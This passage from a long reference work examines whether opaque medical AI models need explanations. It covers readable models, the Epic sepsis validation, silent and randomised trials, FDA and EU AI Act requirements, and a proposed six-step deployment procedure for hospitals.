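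The first suggestion is risky because a team could discard a sound model that merely looks odd, such as the one in Carriero and colleagues' kidney simulation. Explanations are more useful for planning the trial. If developers know that a model responds to portable X-rays, they can include hospitals in it that use them for different kinds of patients.

### Using a readable model instead

If post hoc explanations are unreliable and opaque models are hard to trust outside their test sites, developers could avoid both problems by building a model that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this. Rudin points out that a post hoc explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because it would then be a readable model that could replace the original. If the explanation agrees with the model in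 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which ones.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the methods her team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Their most accurate models were short and based on meaningful facts.

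Methods for finding short models have improved as well. A program can search for the rule f that minimises

(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ · (number of conditions in f)

Here λ is the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, the program adds a condition only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. One such search produced a three-rule list for predicting rearrest, using only age, sex and past offences. On Florida data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that takes more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one.

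Cinà and colleagues cite a medical example, a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that was as accurate as the best machine-learning methods and as easy to read as the scoring sheets doctors already use.

The evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as blood pressure and age. It is much weaker for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin argues that developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy, and that if an opaque model can exploit a hidden pattern, a readable one might find it too. But a readable model needs inputs that its readers understand, and a hidden signal has no name until someone identifies it. Part of the formula in REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, is readable, but nobody knows what its texture features mean.

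Rudin is also too confident about how easily people would notice a shortcut. She writes that the problems in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model, or even with an explained one. Adebayo and colleagues later found that heat maps gave little warning of shortcuts that users didn't already suspect.

Her policy proposals don't depend on these stronger claims. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how well readable models do on the same task, which would take little extra work. For example, REDMOD's developers could report how well a short formula based on age, diabetes and recent weight loss identifies future cancer patients, which would show how much the textures add. The comparison would need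 a large test, though, because a study with 63 cancers is too small to establish that two models are equally accurate.

Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability* sensibly puts validation first, then readable models where they are about as accurate, and reserves post hoc explanations for auditing a model as a whole. If the readable model is less accurate, he would offer hospitals both models.

### What a hospital owes a patient after harm

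Even a model that does more good than harm will sometimes injure a patient, and that patient may want to know why. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026) argue for explanation on these grounds in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*. The duty of candour in UK law requires healthcare providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise, and give an account of the known facts.

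They describe an invented but realistic case in which a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. An AI system classifies her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first. Hours later she goes into septic shock. A review finds that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the model gives a lot of weight to a fast heartbeat. But the investigators can't find out why it discounted her confusion, because the seller won't disclose how the model works.

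Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty. Doctors often don't know why a patient got worse, but others can question them and examine their reasoning. The obstacle here comes from the design of the product. They would therefore require more explanation as the risk rises. An opaque model might be fine for predicting missed appointments, but not for emergency triage. After harm, a hospital should be able to give the patient:

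1. the main clinical facts behind the output;
2. the reasoning, in medical terms;
3. the model's known limits and error rates for similar patients.

Ibrahim and Hudson take seriously the objection that an opaque model might save more lives. They reply that medicine also values accountability and trust, and that human reasoning, though imperfect, can be questioned. This shows that opacity is a drawback, but not that it outweighs a reduction in deaths. They acknowledge that they interviewed no patients or clinicians, so how much patients value explanations is still unclear.

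The duty also seems to require less than their full list. It covers known facts, and a hospital could honestly say that its software gave the patient a low score, that staff relied on it, and that nobody knows exactly why the score was low. The error rates in the third item come from testing and can be reported without explaining the model.

Investigators could often learn the first item by experiment. If the hospital had saved the woman's data and could rerun the same version of the model, it could raise her recorded heart rate from 85 to 115 and see whether the score crossed the alert threshold. It could test her confusion the same way. The sepsis case is therefore a strong argument for keeping records and for access to the model, but a weaker one for banning models that nobody can read. The experiment would be harder with a hidden signal in a scan, because investigators wouldn't know what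 to change.

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

All these arguments hold only if someone can show that a model works, which might mean several things. A 2026 editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warns that predicting well and benefiting patients are different properties that need separate tests. External validation, silent trials and randomised trials come progressively closer to measuring patient benefit.

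External validation is the easiest of the three because researchers can use existing records, but many developers skip it. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, a 2026 review, found that several studies with good results used only internal data or past records from one organisation, and that few used data from many institutions.

A sepsis model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of medical record software, performed worse in an external test than Epic had reported. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

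At the alert threshold they studied, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and flagged 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one case. Some of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from differences in how the two groups defined sepsis.

According to Hackstadt, the model also relied partly on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. A model that does this can look accurate while giving doctors little new information. In Michigan, the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had failed to treat promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

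The model was opaque because it was secret. It was a form of logistic regression, so an outside expert given its inputs and weights could have spotted the test orders among the inputs before any hospital installed it. Rudin's case for readability is very strong for models of this kind.

A model that predicts sepsis from the tests doctors order can pass external validation even though its reasoning is circular, because doctors everywhere order those tests when they already suspect sepsis. Similarly, a model that detects collapsed lungs can pass by recognizing chest tubes in the X-rays. To find the problem in a sepsis model, researchers have to check what clinicians already knew when the alert appeared, as Wong and colleagues did by comparing alerts with antibiotic treatment.

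### A silent trial of aneurysm software

Old records are often tidier than the data a model receives in a working hospital. In a silent trial, the model runs on data from current patients, but the people treating them don't see its output. This lets researchers test it with the hospital's own scanners, staff and patients without putting anyone at risk.

Russo's *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* describes such a trial, which Northwell Health, a large US hospital network, published in October 2026. An aneurysm is a bulge in a weakened artery wall that can cause dangerous bleeding in or around the brain if it bursts. Software from the Israeli company Aidoc processed 3,856 brain CT scans while radiologists read them as usual. When the software and the radiologists disagreed, neuroradiologists decided which reading was correct.

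The software found 84.6% of the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%. However, 92.7% of the radiologists' positive findings were correct, compared with 78.2% of the software's. The software flagged 101 scans that the radiologists had reported as clear, of which 55 had a real aneurysm and 46 were false alarms. The radiologists found 30 aneurysms that the software missed. These figures imply that both found the same 110:

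| | Radiologist reported an aneurysm | Radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Software flagged it** | 110 | 55 |
| **Software did not** | 30 | Unknown |

The software's sensitivity of 84.6% is 165 out of 195 aneurysms, but the 195 excludes any that both the software and the radiologists missed, because the specialists reviewed only the disagreements. If the two missed aneurysms independently, we would expect about 55 × 30 / 110 = 15 more that neither found. Sensitivity would then be about 79% for the software and 67% for the radiologists. The true figures are probably lower still, because tiny aneurysms are hard for both to detect.

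The results also varied within the network. Among inpatients, the software found 18 additional aneurysms and raised only seven false alarms. Among outpatients, it found four additional aneurysms and raised more than four false alarms. One author suggests that inpatient and emergency scans are more complex and give the software more chances to help. The hospital learned where the software was useful without knowing what it responded to.

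A silent trial is therefore a good way to detect a signal that fails on local equipment. It can also expose circular signals, because the software can use only what is in the record when it makes a prediction. Researchers can check whether the alert came before or after the doctor's own suspicion, but they have to think to do so.

But a silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the output, because nobody acts on it. Russo reports that adding the software's findings would have raised the number of detected aneurysms by 39%, or 55 more than the 140 radiologists found. That assumes radiologists would have accepted all 55. They might have rejected some of these and accepted some of the 46 false alarms, since clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong suggestions. It is also unclear how many patients would have benefited, because many of the extra aneurysms were among the smallest.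 A small aneurysm may never burst, and treating it carries risks.

### Randomised trials of ECG alerts and mammography

Measuring a model's benefit to patients requires comparing similar groups treated with and without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody has recorded.

Lin and colleagues ran such a trial in Taiwan, published as *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024). Their model used an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying, and alerted the doctor when the risk was high. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' rates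 of death, was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be very small.

This is the closest a model has come to aspirin's position. The researchers could measure the alerts' effect on deaths without identifying the pattern the model detected in the ECG. They also weren't sure how the alerts helped, although high-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care.

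The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, tested AI in breast screening on more than 105,000 women. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram, marked suspicious areas, and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
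| Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row shows the main result, which concerns cancers that appeared between two screening rounds. These are often cancers that screening missed, so counting them can reveal ones that both the software and the radiologists overlooked, which the aneurysm study couldn't do. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the software if it was at most 20% worse, and it met that criterion. The trial didn't prove that AI reduces these cancers, but even an equal result is valuable because screening with AI needed 44% fewer readings.

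These two trials are the best evidence here that opaque models can be safe and useful without an explanation. They also answer the objection that doctors may follow wrong alerts, which accuracy testing can't do, because the tr results include the effects of whatever clinicians did with the output. If doctors had followed many wrong alerts, any resulting deaths would have counted against the model.

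But a randomised trial can't show whether a model relies on biology or on a stable shortcut. Suppose the ECG model partly detected the type of machine that emergency teams use for their sickest patients. Both groups would contain the same mix of machines, the alerts would still direct attention to patients in danger, and deaths would fall. The benefit in those hospitals would be real, but it might disappear in a hospital that used one type of machine for everyone.

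An average can also hide harm to a small group. Alerts could raise the death rate from 4.3% to 5.3% in a tenth of patients, perhaps because the model falsely reassured doctors about them, and lower it to 3.4% in everyone else. The overall rate would still be 3.6%, as in the Taiwanese trial. In a trial of that size, each arm would have about 800 patients in the affected group, with roughly 42 deaths with alerts and 34 without. A difference of eight deaths could easily be chance, so the researchers would probably miss the harm even if they knew which group to examine.

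### What can still go wrong after a successful trial

| Failure | External validation | Silent trial | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal exists only at the original hospital | Found, if the new hospitals differ enough | Found at the hospital that runs it | Found as a lack of benefit, if run elsewhere |
| The signal comes from doctors' own suspicions | Usually missed | Found, if researchers check the timing | Found as a lack of benefit |
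| Clinicians follow wrong outputs | Missed | Missed | Included in the overall result |
| A small group of patients is harmed | Found only if the group is recorded and large enough | Found only if the group is recorded and large enough | Usually missed |
| Scanners, patients or practices change later | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row describes the main limit of testing. MASAI tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine. A clinic that buys different machines, or serves women with denser breasts or a different mix of cancers, can't assume the same result. The seller may also update the software, so that the clinic no longer uses the version that was tested.

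A model can become less accurate because doctors trust it. If a sepsis model relies on test orders, and doctors start waiting for its alert before they order a test, the model loses that information. A randomised trial could miss this if it ended before the doctors changed their habits.

An explanation can help with these remaining failures because it shows which changes matter. Ten yes-or-no conditions that might affect a model, such as whether the scanner is new or the patient is in bed, can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, far more than any trial could cover. If developers have shown that the model responds to only two of the ten, there are four combinations to test, and the hospital knows which changes should trigger a new test. The explanation has to reach grade 4 on the scale for explanations, because a wrong one would lead the hospital to skip the tests it most needs.

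Without an explanation of what a model has learned, a hospital can still use the model if it has passed a randomised trial. But the hospital would have to treat any change in its equipment, patients or routines as a possible cause of failure, and check the model again each time.

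## What explanation do regulators require?

In the United States, a company can sell an opaque medical model without explaining its predictions if it shows the FDA that the model is safe and effective. US law requires an explanation mainly when the company wants to avoid FDA review. The European Union is due to impose somewhat stricter requirements on most medical AI from August 2028, but it won't require anyone to identify a hidden signal either.

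### The US exemption for decision-support software

The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The FDA issued it on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The table summarises the corrected version's four criteria for the exemption, based on a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

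| Criterion | What the law asks of the software | How the FDA reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system | Images include CT scans, tissue slides and skin photographs. Patterns include ECG traces, genetic sequences and repeated glucose readings, but not a single blood pressure or laboratory result |
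| 2 | It displays, analyses or prints medical information | The information is of a kind that clinicians could discuss with each other or with a patient, and accepted sources support its relevance |
| 3 | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease | It may inform the professional's judgment but not replace or direct it. Software for patients doesn't qualify |
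| 4 | It lets the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it | The company discloses enough for a review, and the decision is not urgent |

Software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device. Most models with hidden signals fail because of the data they analyse. REDMOD analyses CT scans, the networks that recognise race or sex analyse X-rays or retinal photographs, and the Alzheimer's classifier analyses DNA sequences. Any of these would be a device if a company sold it for diagnosis, even if the company could explain every prediction perfectly.

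The FDA has become more lenient about criterion 3. Software that gives one specific diagnosis or instruction still fails it, but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the 2022 guidance treated any risk score for a specific disease as a device. The 2026 version includes several risk scores among its examples of software for which the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules. The agency can easily reverse this policy because it is a decision about enforcement rather than a new reading of the law.

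### What a clinician must be able to review

To meet criterion 4, the FDA recommends that companies do the following, in the software or its labelling:

1. State the purpose of the software, who should use it and for which patients.
2. Identify the required inputs, and explain in plain language how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be.
3. Describe in plain language how the company developed and validated the algorithm. This includes the general approach, the data, and the results of validation studies, with enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the results apply to their own patients.
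4. Show the relevant facts about each patient, and point out problems such as missing or unexpected values.

Companies can use another approach if it also lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation. The FDA expects them to provide adequate information even if the algorithm is proprietary. The recommendation should also be based on information whose meaning clinicians can be expected to understand. REDMOD's texture features would probably not meet that requirement, even if the law allowed exempt software to analyse scans.

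Most of this list describes how a company built and tested the model rather than what the model responds to. A doctor might learn that a company used machine learning on 100,000 records from ten hospitals. That helps the doctor judge whether those patients resemble their own, but it doesn't help predict the next patient's score. The FDA says the summary of the general approach "could include" the model's logic.

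The agency comes closest to demanding an explanation in an example about breast screening. The software reads a patient's record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options. The company has trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and has disclosed its purpose, users and overall performance. According to Innolitics' transcript, the software still fails criterion 4 for three reasons. Clinicians can't tell which facts it takes from the record. They don't know whether the training and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. They also can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation.

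A company could try to meet that last demand with a list of feature scores. But the FDA doesn't specify how to identify the key variables, or ask for proof that the list is faithful to the model. As the diabetes example showed, two common versions of SHAP can give the same input different scores.

Criterion 4 also assumes that a clinician who has the information and enough time can review a recommendation properly. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, especially when they are in a hurry, so it treats software for urgent decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device. However, clinicians in experiments often accepted wrong advice even when they weren't in a hurry.

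### What the FDA asks of a device

A company generally needs the FDA's authorisation before it can sell software that fails a criterion. Most companies with AI devices get it by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning it is at least as safe and effective.

The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* describes what the agency and its Canadian and British counterparts think companies should disclose. Tazbaz (2024) announced it that June in *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The regulators define a model's logic as information about how it reached a result, and explainability as how well a person can understand an explanation of that logic. They say that providing the logic is valuable "when this information is available and easily understood", so a company that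 has no understandable explanation of its model's logic can leave it out.

The regulators are more specific about performance and limits. They recommend disclosing:

- the characteristics of the training and test data, and summaries of clinical studies;
- known biases and ways the model can fail;
- groups of patients who are poorly represented in the data;
- situations in which the inputs will not match the data used to build and test the model;
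- how a hospital can test the device locally, and how the company will monitor it.

These principles are good practice rather than binding rules. The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes in more detail what companies should submit so that the agency can evaluate safety and effectiveness. According to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the submission should include a description of the device, evidence of its performance and a plan for managing risks. The label should explain what the AI does and its limits. Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, said in April 2026 that companies must train their algorithms on data that reflect the intended patients and should validate them in that population, MedTech Dive reported.

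The FDA has marked the draft "Not for implementation". The agency listed finalising it as a second-tier goal in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft became a top priority for the following year. As of early October 2026, the agency had not published a final version.

The FDA generally asks companies for evidence of a device's performance and disclosure of its limits, but does not require them to explain the device's predictions to get authorisation. Reviewers can ask for more information about a particular device, and a good explanation might help a company answer them.

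### A proposal to examine AI like a doctor

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that generate text or other content. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in how the agency regulates these devices.

The proposed approach resembles the way medicine assesses doctors, who have to pass examinations and work under supervision but don't have to explain how their brains work. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two stages. A company would first test the finished device on up to ten kinds of competence, such as recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well across groups of patients. It would then confirm the results using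 one or more of five methods:

- tests on past patients' data;
- a silent trial;
- conversations with actors who play patients;
- clinicians' judgments of real cases;
- a prospective study, which could be a randomised trial.

The required evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. None of the ten competences requires the company to identify what the model responds to. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device companies, strongly supports this. Accepting more uncertainty would save companies money, but if earlier tests had missed a shortcut, patients would be exposed to it until monitoring detected it.

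The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency's head of digital health expects the process to lead to formal guidance.

### What the EU's AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as it must for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Three parts of the Act relate to explanation.

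Article 13, on transparency, requires companies to design a high-risk system so that its users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it unsafe and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain the output, but only "where applicable". Like the American principles, this allows a model with no such features.

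Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. A hospital could meet much of this with training and clear instructions, without knowing what signal the model uses.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Most diagnostic devices are high-risk because of the device rules in Annex I, so patients have no such right when a decision is based on one of these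 devices.

Ibrahim and Hudson's hypothetical sepsis patient would have a better claim to an explanation if she lived in the EU, because her hospital used software to decide which emergency patients to see first. But the hospital might satisfy Article 86 with an account as brief as the one the British duty of candour seems to allow.

### Delays, and a possible exit for medical devices

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* reports that the European Parliament and the member states' governments provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the amendment entered into force in July 2026. Meanwhile, companies must still meet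 the EU's device rules, which require clinical evidence.

The deal also lets the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where the medical device rules already impose similar ones. Machinery got a full exemption from the Act's direct application, but medical devices did not.

A separate reform could change this. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising the device rules to move some software into lower risk classes, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. If software in a lower class no longer needed an outside assessment, it would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) reports that Germany's TÜV association warned in September 2026 that the reform could take medical devices as a whole out of the Act. The association's members earn money by testing products, so they have an interest in keeping the rules. The EU's health ministers were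 still discussing the reform that month, so the August 2028 date stands for now but may never apply to many devices.

### Two models under both systems

Suppose one company sells an opaque model that estimates a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer from a CT scan. Another sells a model that estimates the five-year risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and eight routine blood results. The second model adds up hundreds of small decision trees, so nobody can follow its calculations either.

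| | CT model | Laboratory score |
|---|---|---|
| US status | Device, because it analyses an image | Probably free of device rules in practice, if the company discloses enough |
| Does the FDA review its performance before sale? | Yes | Probably not |
| What must the company explain in the US? | The model's logic is good to share, if available | Enough for a clinician to review the basis of the score |
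| EU status | Device, and high-risk if an outside body has to assess it | The same |
| What must the company explain in the EU from August 2028? | Enough for users to interpret and oversee the output, if it is high-risk | The same |
| Does the patient have a right to an explanation under Article 86? | No, unless the hospital uses the model for a purpose in Annex III | The same |

The laboratory score passes criterion 1 because the FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information. The laboratory machine analysed a signal from the blood sample, but the score uses only the resulting number. The score should also pass criterion 2 if doctors already accept that the eight results are relevant to kidney disease. It may fail criterion 3 because it gives a single risk estimate, but it closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of software it doesn't intend to regulate, which predicts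 cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the FDA treats the score the same way, the company only has to make the disclosures under criterion 4.

Small changes could bring the score under the device rules. In the cardiovascular example, the FDA would regulate the software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants with no established relevance. Repeated measurements can also count as a pattern. The agency's example is software that analyses a series of readings, taken over 24 hours, of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage.

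The EU has no comparable exemption for software whose basis a doctor can review, so it would treat both models as devices. The laboratory score might fall under the separate regulation for diagnostic tests, but the AI Act would impose similar duties.

The American result is odd if the concern is hidden signals. Suppose doctors order one of the eight blood tests only when they already suspect kidney disease, and the model has learned to give a lower score when the result is missing. The company would list the test among the inputs, and the software would show the doctor that the result was missing. Neither disclosure would reveal that the score partly reflected doctors' suspicions. The FDA might never examine this model, but it would review the CT model even if the developers fully understood the textures it relies on.

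### Disclosure without understanding

Under either system, a company can comply without anyone knowing what its model has learned. It can describe the training data, report the accuracy and list the known failures. A company that has never looked for shortcuts has no known ones to report, so a duty to disclose known biases does little to encourage companies to look.

Gonzalez and Newberger raise a related concern about the exemption in their comments on the 6 January version. They consider the disclosure requirements in the 2022 guidance almost impossible to meet, and expect companies with complex or secret algorithms to welcome the new version, which allows more general disclosures. But they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores could harm patients if they have not been properly validated. In Europe, consumer and other civil society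 groups have warned that changes to the AI Act could lead to harm from medical devices (Underwood, 2026, *AI Act Updates Risk ‘Consumer Harm’ From Medical Devices*).

Industry replies that stricter rules would keep useful tools from patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argues that a badly calibrated framework could delay access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber accepts that rules can be too lax as well as too strict, and its comments are about generative AI rather than hidden signals. Still, the Taiwanese ECG trial supports its concern about access, because regulators could have blocked alerts that appear to have reduced deaths if they had required an explanation of the pattern in the ECG.

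That is a good reason not to make a full explanation a condition of sale, but a much weaker objection to requiring more evidence about shortcuts. Regulators could ask companies to report which shortcuts they tested for, how they tested and what they found. A company with a sound but unexplained model could meet that requirement, and buyers would learn which possible shortcuts the company had not tested for.

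Rules written for commercial products may not suit models that hospitals build themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, that Congress create separate rules for models developed and used in academic medical centres. He argues that such models should be regulated, but not as commercial devices.

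## How can a research group decide whether to deploy?

Even when a company has permission to sell a model, each hospital has to decide whether to use it on its own patients. Researchers who build a model themselves face the same decision, often with less evidence. Several expert groups have published frameworks for making it, and they largely agree that a model needs testing on outside patients and monitoring afterwards. The frameworks give much less guidance on explanation, and they don't settle what to do with an accurate model when nobody can identify the signal it uses.

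### What the published frameworks ask

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 recommendations that 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on over two years. It recommends that developers ask a tool's future users whether they need an explanation. In its examples, an explanation is unnecessary for software that outlines an organ but critical for software that makes a diagnosis. If users need explanations, developers should first test computationally whether the explanations are correct, then measure how they affect users' confidence and performance.

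The experts also rated how important each recommendation is for a tool that is ready for patients. They "highly recommended" testing at outside hospitals, testing at the hospital that will use the tool, and asking users whether they need an explanation, but only "recommended" testing the explanation. That seems too lenient, because a hospital that skips this test may use a heat map that makes doctors more confident without making them more accurate.

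*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging a prediction model, 16 on how developers built it and 18 on how researchers tested it. The questions cover, for example, whether the sample was large enough, whether test data leaked into training, and whether the researchers measured calibration and net benefit as well as ranking, but they don't cover explanation. Reviewers then rate the risk of systematic error in the published performance as low, high or unclear.

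One of the questions is whether the model's predictors would be available when doctors want to use it. Reviewers would catch some shortcuts with this question if they could answer it properly. They can easily check named facts such as age and blood pressure, but for an X-ray they can only confirm that doctors would have the image. If a model detects collapsed lungs from chest tubes, the correct answer is no, but a reviewer who didn't know the model was using the tubes would answer yes.

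Two other well-known documents explain how to write up a study. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* covers studies that develop or test prediction models, and DECIDE-AI covers early studies of AI systems in clinical use. Bakumenko and colleagues point out that DECIDE-AI assumes developers have already built in suitable explanations. Following either guideline doesn't show that a model is useful, because a paper can fully comply while reporting that its model is useless.

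Stanford Health Care's assessments of fair, useful and reliable models, known as FURM, more directly address the decision a hospital has to make. Its data scientists carry out an ethical review, simulate how much good a model would do given the staff available to act on its output, and estimate whether the hospital can afford to keep it running. Of the first six tools they assessed, two moved on to planning and implementation. The simulations depend on the model staying as accurate in use as it was in testing, but a model that relies on a shortcut may be less accurate in use.

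The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists its seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff training. The list does not include explaining a model's predictions. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings* reports that hospitals should validate tools locally before deployment and monitor them continuously. The guidance is voluntary, and the Joint Commission describes it as an initial, high-level document.

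Hospitals must therefore decide how good a model has to be, who makes the decision, and whether an unidentified signal should count against it. They also can't assume that developers have done the outside testing that the frameworks recommend. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* (Lee, In and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 publications on predicting lung complications around the time of surgery, of which only nine reported a test at an independent institution.

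### A procedure in six steps

A research group can fill these gaps by writing down six things before it deploys a model. The last column of the table shows which parts come from the frameworks. The rest is a synthesis made for this reference, and no professional body has adopted it.

| Step | What the group writes down | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use | Which patients, what action a positive result triggers, how much harm each kind of error does, and what patients get now | Intended use and comparison: Lekadir and colleagues, Moons and colleagues. Listing the harm of each error: synthesis, based on net benefit |
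| 2. Signal | Whether the signal is identified and sensible, identified and spurious, partly identified, or unidentified | Synthesis |
| 3. Evidence | The tests that the state of the signal calls for | The tests: the frameworks. Matching them to the signal: synthesis |
| 4. Pass marks | The results the model must achieve, fixed before anyone sees them | A plan with metrics: Lekadir and colleagues. Pass marks fixed in advance: synthesis, based on clinical trials |
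| 5. Decider | A person or committee independent of the developers | Governance: Lekadir and colleagues, Joint Commission. Independence: synthesis |
| 6. Monitoring | What the hospital will measure, and what will make it withdraw the model | Monitoring: the same two. Withdrawal conditions fixed in advance: synthesis |

The statement of use has to be specific enough for a doctor to estimate the harm of a false alarm, such as "Offer an MRI within a month to adults with new diabetes whose CT scan scores above the threshold." "Detect pancreatic cancer early" is too vague because it doesn't say which test follows, and a false alarm that leads to an MRI scan does far less harm than one that leads to a biopsy.

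The evidence a group needs then depends on how much it knows about the signal.

| State of the signal | When it applies | Evidence needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Identified and sensible | A tested explanation predicts the model's scores, and clinicians agree that the signal suits the use | External validation, and a local test under the conditions that affect the signal |
| Identified and spurious | A tested explanation predicts the scores, but the signal would mislead doctors in this use | No test result is enough. The developers have to remove the signal, retrain the model and start again |
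| Partly identified | A tested explanation predicts only some of the scores | External validation and a silent trial, plus a randomised trial if an error could do serious harm |
| Unidentified | No explanation has passed a test | The same, with a new local test after any change in equipment, patients or software |

An explanation counts as "tested" if it has grade 4 on the scale for explanations, or grade 3 if the model will be used only at the hospitals where developers tested the explanation. A plausible account isn't enough. By this standard, the signal in the Alzheimer's blood test is unidentified, and the one in the colorectal cancer model is partly identified at best.

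Whether a signal is sensible also depends on what the model is used for. The model that learned that asthmatics with pneumonia rarely die could help a hospital forecast next month's deaths, as long as asthmatics keep getting intensive care. It would be dangerous if doctors used it to decide whom to send home.

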